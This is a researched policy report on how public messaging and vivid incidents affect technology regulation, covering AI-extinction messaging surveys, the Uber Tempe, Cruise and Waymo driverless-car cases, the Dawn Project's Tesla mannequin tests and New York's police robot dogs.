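Campaigners who fear extinction from AI disagree about whether to lead with that risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They base this partly on surveys, including a June 2025 poll of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. When asked about AI itself, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

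In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Jobs ranked first, children second and extinction last.

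This kind of test ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show that the top message would get anyone to sign a petition or that the bottom one would have no effect. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaign could say on a theme. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a single line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. That line told a story, and on jobs and children too, a direct statement of the risk did better than vivid stories that seemed remote from people's lives. The test is therefore better evidence for choosing subjects close to the audience's lives than for presenting any subject vividly.

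Trippenbach and colleagues infer three reasons why extinction messages are weak: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these tendencies in the case of AI, though psychologists have studied all three in other settings.

They also infer that a public movement about near-term harms would lead to rules that help against catastrophe. Anger over suicides linked to chatbots, for instance, might lead to mandatory safety testing before release and independent audits, which a government could later use against larger dangers. Their model is environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy merged into one agenda. They concede that such a campaign could stop at age limits for chatbots. Another difficulty is that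 people in their focus groups who worried about their jobs rarely saw this as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain.

### The case for stating the extinction argument directly

Others think that campaigners who fear extinction should say so even if the message scores poorly in tests, partly as a matter of honesty. In the comments under the summary of Georgiadis's study, one person objected to measuring success by how many people have a new nightmare. A member of the Observatory replied that people have a right to know and can cope with the emotion, and that nobody regrets having learned about climate change in the 1990s.

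There is also some evidence that the direct argument persuades. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the talk himself. He presented his case in 13 minutes, and Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 29 raised their estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment and 6 lowered it. The median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%, although the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

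People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The participants had chosen to attend an evening talk about extinction, and there was no control group, so the result is weak evidence of how voters who would rather avoid the subject would respond.

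That limits how far it answers Trippenbach and colleagues, who asked what would get the wider public to act. The Harvard survey and the Observatory's studies measured belief among people who had already agreed to listen. An argument can convince most people who hear it in full, yet fewer people may pick it than a message about jobs when asked which would make them sign a petition.

Campaigners may not have to choose between talking about present harms and talking about extinction. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract people from present harms. Engagious's script began with jobs and children, then moved on to catastrophe. In its July groups, participants supported all six of the proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Campaigns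 may therefore be able to win support for those policies without first convincing people about extinction.

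## Driverless-car crashes in Tempe and San Francisco, and the 2026 freeway ban

Driverless cars have a longer public record than most AI systems. Companies have tested them on American roads for more than a decade, cameras have recorded some of their failures, and officials can take them off the road within days. The record includes a death in Arizona in 2018, a serious injury in San Francisco in 2023 and a run of construction-zone errors on California freeways in 2026. These incidents were unplanned, unlike the tests in which campaigners ran Teslas into child-sized dummies.

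### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an Uber operator behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Herzberg was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an automated vehicle.

Three days later, the Tempe police released a short video from two cameras in the car. The outward camera shows Herzberg coming out of the dark into the headlights, and the clip stops just before the impact. The inward camera shows the operator looking down for several seconds and then looking up in shock.

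The video was alarming, but it showed little of what had gone wrong. The road looks so dark that the crash seems hard to avoid, and the operator's glance looks like the only mistake. In November 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software repeatedly reclassified her because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. The Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and it also blamed Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's lack of oversight.

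### What the crash did to public opinion

*Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of American adults about automated vehicles, with a particular interest in pedestrians and cyclists. The survey happened to begin about two weeks before the crash, ran until April 30 and collected 1,409 responses. After the crash, people's general impression of the vehicles, trust in them, acceptance of them and sense of safety around them all dropped significantly. Within about a month, everything except the sense of safety had returned to its earlier level.

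Most disaster research has to rely on what people remember thinking beforehand, so a survey with answers from before the event is valuable. But this survey asked different people before and after the crash, and because it closed six weeks after the crash, it cannot show whether the sense of safety recovered later.

The motoring organisation AAA has a longer series of surveys on how many American drivers would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, reported that the share fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December, then rose to 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after Herzberg's death. Each survey covered about 1,000 people, which gives the ten-point rise a margin of error of roughly four points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise was steepest among millennials, from 49% to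 64%. Overall, it reversed only two-thirds of the previous year's fall, leaving drivers slightly less afraid than in early 2017, before any such death.

AAA's figure was still 71% in early 2019. It fell to 55% in 2022, jumped to 68% in early 2023 and was 61% in early 2025. The 13-point jump in 2023 was larger than the one after Tempe, and it came months before the San Francisco crash and followed no comparable death. If fear can rise that much without a famous crash, some of the 2018 rise may also have had other causes.

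Between April 2018 and early 2025, the share of drivers afraid of self-driving vehicles fell from 73% to 61%, but the share who said they would trust one also fell, from 20% to 13%. The share who were unsure rose from 7% to about a quarter.

Reactions on social media were sharper. For *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (2021), Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues collected more than 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the crash. Negative tweets about self-driving technology rose from 14% to 46%, and negative tweets about Uber from 19% to 30%. These figures measure the tone of the conversation better than they measure opinion, because a tweet that only reports a death is likely to count as negative, whatever its writer thinks of driverless cars. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, also died in a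 crash that month, and the researchers could not fully separate the two events.

An earlier Tesla death had much less effect. A driver using Autopilot died in Florida on May 7, 2016, and the news broke on June 30. Lienert's *Effect of Tesla Crash on Public Views of Driverless Cars* described two surveys from that July. The consulting firm AlixPartners surveyed more than 1,500 Americans and found that interest in self-driving had dropped by about three percentage points since a survey six weeks earlier, while awareness of the technology had risen by about ten. The Boston Consulting Group found no significant change over the past year among consumers in the United States, Germany and China. The share of Chinese respondents willing to ride in a self-driving car had risen from 75% to 81%.

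The Tempe video may not explain the difference, because the cases also differ in other ways. The man who died in 2016 had chosen to use Autopilot in his own car, whereas Herzberg was crossing a road and had made no such choice, so people could more easily imagine themselves in her place. The surveys also asked different questions, one about interest and the other about fear.

### Arizona, Congress and the crash-reporting order

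Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had welcomed Uber's test cars in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company would not apply for a testing permit. On March 26, 2018, eight days after the crash and five days after the police released the video, Ducey suspended Uber's testing on Arizona's public roads. In his letter to the company, he called the video "disturbing and alarming".

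That is unusually direct evidence that a film influenced an official. But a pedestrian's death would have put pressure on Ducey even without the video, and he may have mentioned it because so many people had seen it. The suspension also changed little at first. Korosec reported that Uber had already halted its tests in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto. Other companies could keep testing in Arizona, which had no permit system like California's.

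Congress was considering a bill that would have let companies put far more driverless cars on the road with exemptions from federal safety standards, and would have limited states' power to regulate how the cars perform. The House passed its version in September 2017, and a Senate committee approved another a month later. The full Senate never voted on its bill, which lapsed at the end of 2018. Herzberg's death gave the bill's opponents a strong example, but several Democratic senators had raised safety objections before the crash. If the crash had an effect here, it helped stop a law that would have loosened the rules, an effect that a count of new laws would miss.

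In June 2021, three years after the Tempe crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems. This was the first broad federal duty to report such crashes, and NHTSA imposed it under its existing powers. Tempe was probably one cause among several, because the delay was longer than the two years in which Birkland looked for the effects of disasters, and the order also covers Autopilot and similar systems, which had their own series of crashes.

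After investigating Herzberg's death, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads. But these assessments are still voluntary, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, and companies have tended to submit only high-level descriptions of their products.

### Three weeks in San Francisco

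In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates for-hire transport, let Cruise (a General Motors subsidiary) and Waymo (a sister company of Google) expand their driverless taxi services in San Francisco. The city's lawyers asked the commission to reconsider, and emergency crews complained that the cars got in their way. Later that month a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring the car's passenger, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city.

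The crash that led to Cruise losing its permits happened that October. VentureBeat, a technology news site, quoted the DMV's suspension order at length, and KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, reported what other agencies did.

- October 2: At about 9:30 pm a human driver hits a woman in the crossing at Fifth and Market Streets, throws her into the path of a Cruise car and drives off. The Cruise car brakes hard, runs over her and stops. It then tries to pull over with her underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.
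- October 3: Cruise shows video of the crash to officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol. According to the DMV, the footage ended at the first stop and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. Cruise maintained that it had played the complete video several times.
- October 13: The DMV receives the full footage. It had asked for it after learning of the dragging from another government agency.
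- October 16: NHTSA, which is opening an investigation, writes in a memo that Cruise may not have taken enough care around pedestrians.
- October 24: The DMV suspends Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service, with immediate effect. The Public Utilities Commission then suspends its permit to carry passengers. Cruise may still test with a safety driver.

The missing footage was central to the order. The DMV described what Cruise showed on October 3, where the video stopped, how officials learned of the rest and when they received it. It wrote that Cruise had failed to disclose a manoeuvre that "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". The California DMV's public notice, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), listed misrepresentation as a ground for suspension separate from the finding that the cars were unsafe.

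The timing gives some idea of how much the injury, the images and the concealment each mattered. By October 3 the DMV knew that a driverless car had run over a pedestrian, but it did not suspend the permits. It suspended them three weeks later, after learning that the car had also dragged her and that Cruise had apparently left this out of its account. Either discovery could have prompted the suspension, and because officials learned of both together, the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

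The fire engine collision in August is a partial comparison. It caused an injury, but there was no dispute about disclosure, and the DMV asked Cruise to reduce its fleet. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first day, it might have faced a similar limit in October. But the August injury was much less serious, and running over a woman and then dragging her might have led to a suspension even with full disclosure.

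The video seems to have mattered mainly as proof. The DMV asked to see it only after hearing about the dragging in a conversation. The full video let officials confirm what had happened and compare it with what Cruise had shown them. A detailed written account from a trusted source could have served much the same purpose, though Cruise could have disputed it more easily.

Later findings support the view that concealment weighed heavily, though they make it look less like a simple plan to hide the video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials in at least three meetings from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise then told them about the dragging. The company also left the dragging out of a written crash report to NHTSA, where one sentence could have told regulators what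 the unseen footage showed. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Phil Ting, a local member of the state assembly, took his first Cruise ride the week before the suspension and found it safe and cautious, but he still applauded the DMV's decision. His reaction is a small piece of evidence that people don't simply follow their own experience.

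### Permit powers before and after Cruise

The DMV could act against Cruise in a day because the legislature had given it authority over driverless cars in 2012, and its permit rules already let it suspend a company immediately if the public was at risk. Weeks before the Cruise crash, a bill to require human operators in driverless trucks had passed both houses easily, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He said the DMV's existing authority was enough. Although the bill had no famous crash behind it, we can't conclude that one would have saved it, because Newsom did not introduce such a requirement after the Cruise crash either.

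The DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, and they are the best place to look for a lasting effect of the Cruise case. According to Inside Global Tech, the DMV may revoke a permit if a company's cars pose an unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The Cruise car made an existing injury worse, and the grounds that the DMV listed in 2023 contain no such phrase. This suggests that the case may have influenced the new rules, but the wording alone does not prove it.

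Other parts of the rules have less to do with the dragging. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Some of these duties come from a 2024 state law that Ting wrote. They deal with the blocked fire engines and traffic jams that San Francisco had complained about for months, which were less shocking than the crash at Fifth and Market. Many small, well-documented complaints may have shaped these rules more than the crash did.

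The rules on crash footage do not quite fit the Cruise case. The California DMV regulation lets the agency demand images, video and sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, but the footage that Cruise failed to convey came from after the collision. The DMV can ask for other material, because the list of examples is open-ended, but a rule written in response to the dragging would surely have mentioned what happens after the impact.

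The new rules also let the DMV limit where a company's cars drive, how fast they go, how many there are and in what weather they operate, without suspending the whole permit. The DMV used this power within seven months.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, several of its cars drove into active construction zones. The company paused freeway rides and filed a federal recall report in June that described more than a dozen times its cars had entered closed work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo gradually resumed the rides from late July.

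The problem returned on November 5, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, holding back all the lanes behind them. A driver filmed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down, and the clip spread widely on social media.

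On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the Route 101 entries had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

The ban came within five days after the clip, but the DMV gave a different reason for it. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, pointed to the repeated entries into zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, Groveman said the encounter with the police also contributed.

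Most of the case against Waymo predated the video of the traffic break. The state had restricted the company after the May incidents, nearly six months before the video was filmed, and the company's fixes had then failed. The DMV also did not publish its order until November 17, which would be a strange delay if it wanted to be seen responding to a popular video.

The police encounter did affect the terms of the ban. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that Waymo must show its cars can handle both emergency vehicles and construction zones before it can return to the freeways. The DMV would have had less reason to require the emergency-vehicle part if the cars had only entered construction zones. But the incident may have mattered more than the film of it, since the officers involved worked for the state and could have reported it themselves.

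### An 82% lower crash rate and a specific hazard

Waymo's safety record makes the ban look like an overreaction. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported these figures alongside the ban. A critic can argue that a regulator who read the statistics would welcome such cars, and that California banned them because of a few frightening scenes in which nobody was hurt. The ban could even lead to more injuries in ordinary collisions that attract no attention, because passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will now travel with human drivers, who may crash more often.

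Research from outside Waymo also supports the general safety advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

But an average over all roads can hide a serious fault on a few of them. Suppose one in every thousand miles a Waymo drives is past a freeway work zone, where it crashes at ten times the average human rate, or 40.6 times per million miles. If its rate is 1.28 everywhere else, its overall rate is 0.999 × 1.28 + 0.001 × 40.6, or about 1.32. That is still 67.5% below the human rate, compared with 68.5% without the fault, so a regulator watching only the average would barely notice a hazard that could kill road workers.

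The Institute's results vary by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reported that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Given such large differences between cities, results may also differ between freeways and side streets.

The crash figures also don't include the events behind the ban. A car that drives into a work zone and hits nobody doesn't add to the injury count. Permit law lets the DMV act before someone is hurt, without waiting for the injury rate to rise. States treat human drivers similarly. A person who repeatedly drives into closed roads can lose their licence, even if people their age are safe drivers on average.

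This reply is stronger because Waymo's cars share their software. A fault in one is probably a fault in all of them, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects only one car. Three cars entering the same closure suggests a common error more than bad luck. Updates also change the cars over time, and the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that older versions drove.

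The reply shows that the DMV had a good reason to act, but vivid events may still influence which hazards the agency pursues. The DMV has wide discretion. Lawyers writing for Inside Global Tech point out that the 2026 rules never define "unreasonable risk". The rules also let the DMV question a company about an incident after a credible report on a publicly accessible platform, which would include a social media video. A fault that makes good video may therefore get attention sooner than an equally dangerous one that nobody films.

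On balance, the charge of overreaction is weak. The DMV had already tried a milder response, and it banned the cars only from the roads where the fault had appeared. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets. The charge would be stronger if the DMV had suspended the whole service after the clip, because Waymo's overall record would then have been directly relevant.

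Comparing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter closed work zones, per mile of freeway, would settle the matter. Human drivers also enter them, and the 82% figure does not cover these incidents. The 2026 rules will give the state more data of its own. Companies must report their crashes to the California DMV in the detail that NHTSA's 2021 order requires, even if NHTSA withdraws that order. They must also report each car's mileage every quarter, but the regulation requires only the total miles on public roads, so officials may still be unable to calculate a separate rate for freeways.

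## Child mannequins as evidence against Tesla's driving software

Since 2022 the Dawn Project, a Californian campaign group, has staged and filmed collisions between Teslas and child-sized mannequins, and paid to show the films to politicians. The group campaigns against Full Self-Driving (FSD), an optional Tesla package that steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets. Despite the package's name, the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary.

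### The films and the Super Bowl advertisement

The group ran its best-known test on June 21, 2022, at a racetrack in Rosamond, California. Test driver Art Haynie approached a stationary mannequin three times in a Model 3, at 24, 27 and 25 miles per hour, according to *Industry experts cast doubt over controversial Tesla Full Self Driving failure tests* (Askew, 2022). The car hit the mannequin each time. The group released the film that August with a national television campaign. Its founder, Dan O'Dowd, wrote that Teslas would "indiscriminately mow down children" (Fortune, 2022), and he wanted NHTSA to ban the software.

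O'Dowd funds the group and runs Green Hills Software, which has developed its own driving software. CBS News' *One Super Bowl ad accused Tesla of putting children at risk* described that technology as a direct competitor to Tesla's. He could therefore gain if regulators restrict Tesla. That doesn't make the films false, but it means viewers need evidence they can check without trusting him.

On February 12, 2023, the group aired a 30-second advertisement during the Super Bowl. The group paid $598,000 for regional slots, while a national slot cost roughly $7 million. O'Dowd chose Washington and the state capitals of California, Florida, Georgia, New York and Texas so that politicians and regulators would see the advertisement. That week Tesla recalled nearly every car with the software.

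### The recall of February 2023

The order of events comes mainly from Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), which the company had to file with NHTSA. The motoring site autoevolution traced the investigation behind it.

- August 13, 2021: NHTSA starts investigating crashes between emergency vehicles and Teslas on Autopilot.
- June 2022: NHTSA moves the investigation to a more advanced stage.
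- August 9, 2022: The Dawn Project releases its mannequin film.
- January 25, 2023: NHTSA tells Tesla about concerns with FSD in four situations and asks for a recall.
- February 7: Tesla decides on a recall, while disagreeing with NHTSA's analysis.
- February 12: The Super Bowl advertisement airs.
- February 15: Tesla files the recall report, which covers 362,758 cars.
- February 16: O'Dowd declares a partial victory.

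The advertisement cannot have caused the recall. NHTSA had asked for it 18 days before the broadcast, and Tesla had agreed five days before.

The film from August 2022 is harder to rule out, because it came more than five months before NHTSA's request. But NHTSA said it had found the problems in tests during its own investigation, as Krisher reported for the Associated Press, and that investigation was a year old when the film appeared. The four problems were driving through some intersections on a yellow light about to change, stopping for the wrong length of time at stop signs, adjusting speed poorly where the limit changes, and going straight from a turn-only lane. None concerned pedestrians. If the film had persuaded NHTSA to act, the agency would presumably have asked Tesla to fix how its cars respond to a child in the road.

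NHTSA had also obtained a smaller recall of the same software in February 2022, four months before the racetrack test, because it let cars roll slowly through stop signs. But O'Dowd had already attacked FSD in a newspaper advertisement by then.

O'Dowd said that Tesla had "finally acknowledged" the flaws his group had found and that "to that extent, we have achieved our goal", but he called the remedy "woefully inadequate" (Hetzner, 2023, *The tech CEO behind the Super Bowl ad warning against self-driving tech*). Tesla had acknowledged very little, since it disputed NHTSA's findings even as it agreed to the recall. A better defence of O'Dowd is that his group had reported many faults besides the mannequin collisions, and some may match the four in the recall. If so, the group was right about those faults, but there is still no sign that it caused the recall.

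### Later campaigns and the official record

The group bought regional Super Bowl slots again in February 2024, this time for $552,000. One advertisement claimed that FSD's failure to stop for school buses had led to a crash in North Carolina that put a student in hospital. It was not clear that the software had been driving. CarAdvice's *‘Boycott Tesla’* noted that a fact-check attached to O'Dowd's videos on X attributed the crash to a person driving manually, while NHTSA was still investigating.

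A second advertisement displayed the seal of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) without permission. In one of the few official responses to the campaign, the Board wrote that this falsely implied its endorsement, and the group blurred the seal in its online video. Electrek's *The Dawn Project got in trouble with the feds* reproduces the letter. The NTSB (2024) also stated publicly that it did not endorse the group's work.

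In June 2025, shortly before Tesla launched its driverless taxis in Austin, the group staged a live demonstration there. A Model Y running FSD passed a stopped school bus with its stop sign out and hit a child-sized dummy in all eight runs. The group then sent a report to members of Congress and NHTSA, according to Autobody News' *Group Calls for Tesla Full Self-Driving Software Ban After Failed Safety Tests*.

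The campaign did gain access to legislators. In March 2026 Robert O'Dowd testified for the group at a California Senate hearing on driverless cars. He told senators that the group had supplied video of Teslas ignoring school zones, stop signs and closed roads, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026). His opening statement didn't mention the mannequins. The California State Senate later published a senator's press release that quoted his figure of 59 deaths in crashes involving FSD or Autopilot.

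*Autonomous Vehicles in California* (2026), a background paper by the California Senate Transportation Committee's staff, discusses Tesla at length but does not cite the Dawn Project's mannequin tests. The staff were concerned about a loophole that leaves FSD outside the state's permit rules for autonomous vehicles because a human must supervise it, even though Tesla had marketed it as self-driving. The Dawn Project has asked lawmakers to close the same loophole, but its mannequin films are a poor argument for doing so because they show how the software drives, and the loophole concerns how the law classifies it.

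Federal documents follow a similar pattern. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a new investigation of FSD over traffic violations such as running red lights. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) gives owners' complaints, crash reports and media reports as the reasons, and the articles it lists came from *MotorTrend*, *Business Insider* and *Forbes*. About a week earlier, two senators had urged the agency to investigate FSD at railway crossings. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025), relied partly on film, but Tesla owners had recorded it when their own cars failed at crossings.

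Video also supported a petition that NHTSA received in September 2026, alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in school zones. The petitioner, whom NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) does not name, supplied three video links. NHTSA agreed to evaluate the claim and must then decide whether to investigate further. Officials do use video, then, but in these two cases it concerned cars on public roads. None of these state or federal documents cites the mannequin tests.

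### Disputes over the tests

The first dispute was over whether FSD was on. Fred Lambert of Electrek, an electric-car news site, pointed out that the car's screen in the 2022 film did not show the blue line that appears when FSD is driving. He suspected that the software could not work on a closed track because it relies on map data. The Dawn Project responded with a sworn statement from Haynie and raw footage from inside the car. *Controversy Erupts Over Video of FSD Tesla Striking Child Mannequin* (Stumpf, 2022) said this footage appeared to show that FSD was engaged. Lambert objected that the footage also showed warnings that appear only below 20 miles per hour, slower than the group had reported.

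Tesla demanded a retraction two days after the film came out. Its *Cease and Desist* (2022), citing Electrek, called the testing "seriously deceptive and likely fraudulent". Collision Repair Magazine noted that several of the rebuttals came from influencers and newsrooms affiliated with Tesla, so some of O'Dowd's critics also had an interest in the result.

The group's next tests dealt with the objection better. In October 2022 it moved to a public road in Goleta, California, where it pulled a mannequin across the car's path. The Dawn Project said the driver filmed the screen on every run to show that FSD was on. Tesla owners also ran their own tests, some hoping to discredit the original film. Some of their cars avoided the dummies and others hit them. The owners' collisions are useful evidence because they don't depend on O'Dowd's honesty, and the mixed results suggest that the software's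 response varied with the conditions.

Another objection is that a car might distinguish a dummy from a real child, in which case hitting the dummy would reveal little about the danger to children. Tesla is in a weak position to argue this, because its own letter cited as evidence Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tests in which two Tesla models avoided child dummies. Those results don't refute the films, because the Institute was rating automatic emergency braking, which is a separate feature from FSD.

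In the Austin demonstration, a driver who obeyed the bus's stop sign would have been stationary before the dummy crossed. Some viewers argued afterwards that no human could have stopped in time, but this overlooks the car's earlier failure to stop for the sign. The car was travelling at about 20 miles per hour and braked to a full stop, but too late, according to *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies* (Dnistran, 2025). The Dawn Project (2026) later claimed that the software had not braked in any of the runs. That conflict is a reason to rely more on the footage than on the group's description of it.

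### Experiments and displays

The sociologist of science Harry Collins distinguishes experiments from public displays. The result of an experiment is uncertain, and specialists may argue for years about what it means. The organiser of a display already expects a particular result and arranges the event so that the audience will see it clearly.

His example is a train crash staged by Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, which moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in strong steel containers called flasks. The public was uneasy about this, so in 1984 the Board drove a train into a flask at 100 miles per hour while millions of people watched on television. The flask survived and lost very little pressure. Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, recount how the Board's chairman, Walter Marshall, told the cameras that anyone still unconvinced would not be convinced by anything. Conventional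 tests could have taught engineers most of what the crash did, as IFLScience points out, but the Board staged it to reassure the public.

The flask really did withstand the impact, and the Teslas may really have hit the mannequins, but someone watching at home cannot tell how much the result depended on the conditions the organiser chose. The flask's survival at one angle and speed doesn't show that it would survive every serious accident. Tesla has also used a demonstration to promote its driving software, in a 2016 video that one of its engineers later testified the company had staged.

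Demonstrations can be more informative when they go wrong. In 2023 the Tesla investor Ross Gerber took O'Dowd for a drive to show how safe FSD was, and the car ran a stop sign, according to socalTECH's *The Dawn Project Keeps Up Campaign Against Tesla* (2023). Gerber had wanted the opposite result, so he had no motive to arrange the failure. But the Dawn Project chose to publicise it, and would have had less reason to publicise an uneventful drive.

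### The same film from two failure rates

Suppose program A hits a mannequin in one run out of two, and program B in one run out of 1,000. A campaign group tests each program until it has filmed one collision, then broadcasts only that run. On average it needs two runs with A and 1,000 with B, but the films look the same. Viewers can infer that each program is capable of hitting a mannequin in those conditions, but they cannot tell that A is 500 times as likely to do it.

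A single genuine failure disproves a claim that the car always stops, and even a low failure rate can matter. If each of the 362,758 recalled cars met a child in its path once a year and no driver intervened, A would hit about 181,000 children and B about 360. A regulator might ban A at once but give the maker of B time to fix it. It would also want to know how often human drivers fail in the same situation. *The dishonesty of The Dawn Project's anti-Tesla Super Bowl ad*, a post by a Tesla owner who distrusts FSD, criticises the group for leaving out this information. It also asks who the "90%" were that, according to the advertisement, wanted the software banned.

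The film is much more informative if the group discloses every run. Three collisions in three runs would happen one time in eight with A, but one time in a billion with B. Eight collisions in eight runs, as in Austin, would happen only one time in 256 even with A. If the group made no other runs there, the failure rate in those conditions was probably well above one in two.

Hidden retakes are also a less likely explanation than they may seem. If a run takes five minutes, a crew can do 96 in an eight-hour day. If it were testing B, its chance of filming at least three collisions that day would be about one in 7,500. The Dawn Project reported making its three racetrack runs on a single day, so it is unlikely to have been filming failures as rare as B's.

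It would be easier to search for conditions in which the software fails. A crew could vary the mannequin's clothes, its position and the light until the software missed it every time, then film three runs and truthfully report three failures. Reporting the number of runs would not reveal that search. A regulator could deal with both problems by fixing the conditions and the number of runs in advance, publishing every result, and testing human drivers on the same course.

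## Police robots, armed robot dogs and a film about killer drones

The Dawn Project's films show real cars hitting mannequins. Police robots in New York and San Francisco caused political rows even though no robot had failed, and in 2017 diplomats at the United Nations (UN) watched a film about weapons that did not exist. In the police and UN cases, people objected to what the machines might be used for, and reliability mattered much less.

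### New York's robot dog

The American company Boston Dynamics sells a four-legged robot called Spot for about $75,000, mainly for inspecting factories and building sites. *Robot Dogs for Surveillance and Policing* (Pusic and Garon, 2024) reports that the New York Police Department acquired one in December 2020. It became known as Digidog. Officers steer it by remote control, unlike the robots that language models have controlled in laboratory demonstrations.

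In February 2021 officers took Digidog to a Bronx home during an apparent hostage-taking, and video of the robot walking down the street spread online. A second clip, in April, showed it at a public housing building in Manhattan. Neither clip showed the robot malfunctioning or hurting anyone, but members of the public, city councillors and civil liberties groups criticised it fiercely, and the police department ended the contract on April 22.

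There is good evidence that the videos mattered. The cancellation came within two weeks of the second clip and about four months before the contract would have expired. John Miller, a deputy police commissioner, told the *New York Times* that the robot had become a target in arguments about race and surveillance. The robot was a symbol in Kingdon's sense, because many New Yorkers were already angry about policing after the previous summer's Black Lives Matter demonstrations.

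The contract was also easy to end. It was worth roughly $94,000 out of an annual police budget of more than $5 billion, and the department could cancel it without a vote.

The robot was gone for two years. Eric Adams, a former police officer, won the 2021 election for mayor partly because voters were worried about crime. In April 2023 he announced in Times Square that the city was buying two robot dogs. With supporting technology they cost about $750,000, eight times as much as the cancelled contract, and the city paid with assets that police had seized. Adams had no ban to repeal, because the 2021 protest had only ended a contract.

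Less visible police software also met resistance in New York, and in this case it led the City Council to pass the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, by 44 votes to 6, in June 2020. The Act makes the police disclose the surveillance technology they use and the data they collect. It covers software such as facial recognition, which the department had used since 2011. But the Act only requires disclosure, so the police kept their facial recognition software, while they returned Digidog to its maker.

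The Act was still in force when the police brought the robots back. In June 2023 the Legal Aid Society, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, accused the police of not properly disclosing how they would use the new dogs, and asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of visibility. Councillors proposed the POST Act in 2017, but it passed only after the police response to the 2020 demonstrations. Those demonstrations followed the video of a police officer murdering George Floyd in Minneapolis. A vivid video that showed no surveillance software probably helped to pass a law on such software.

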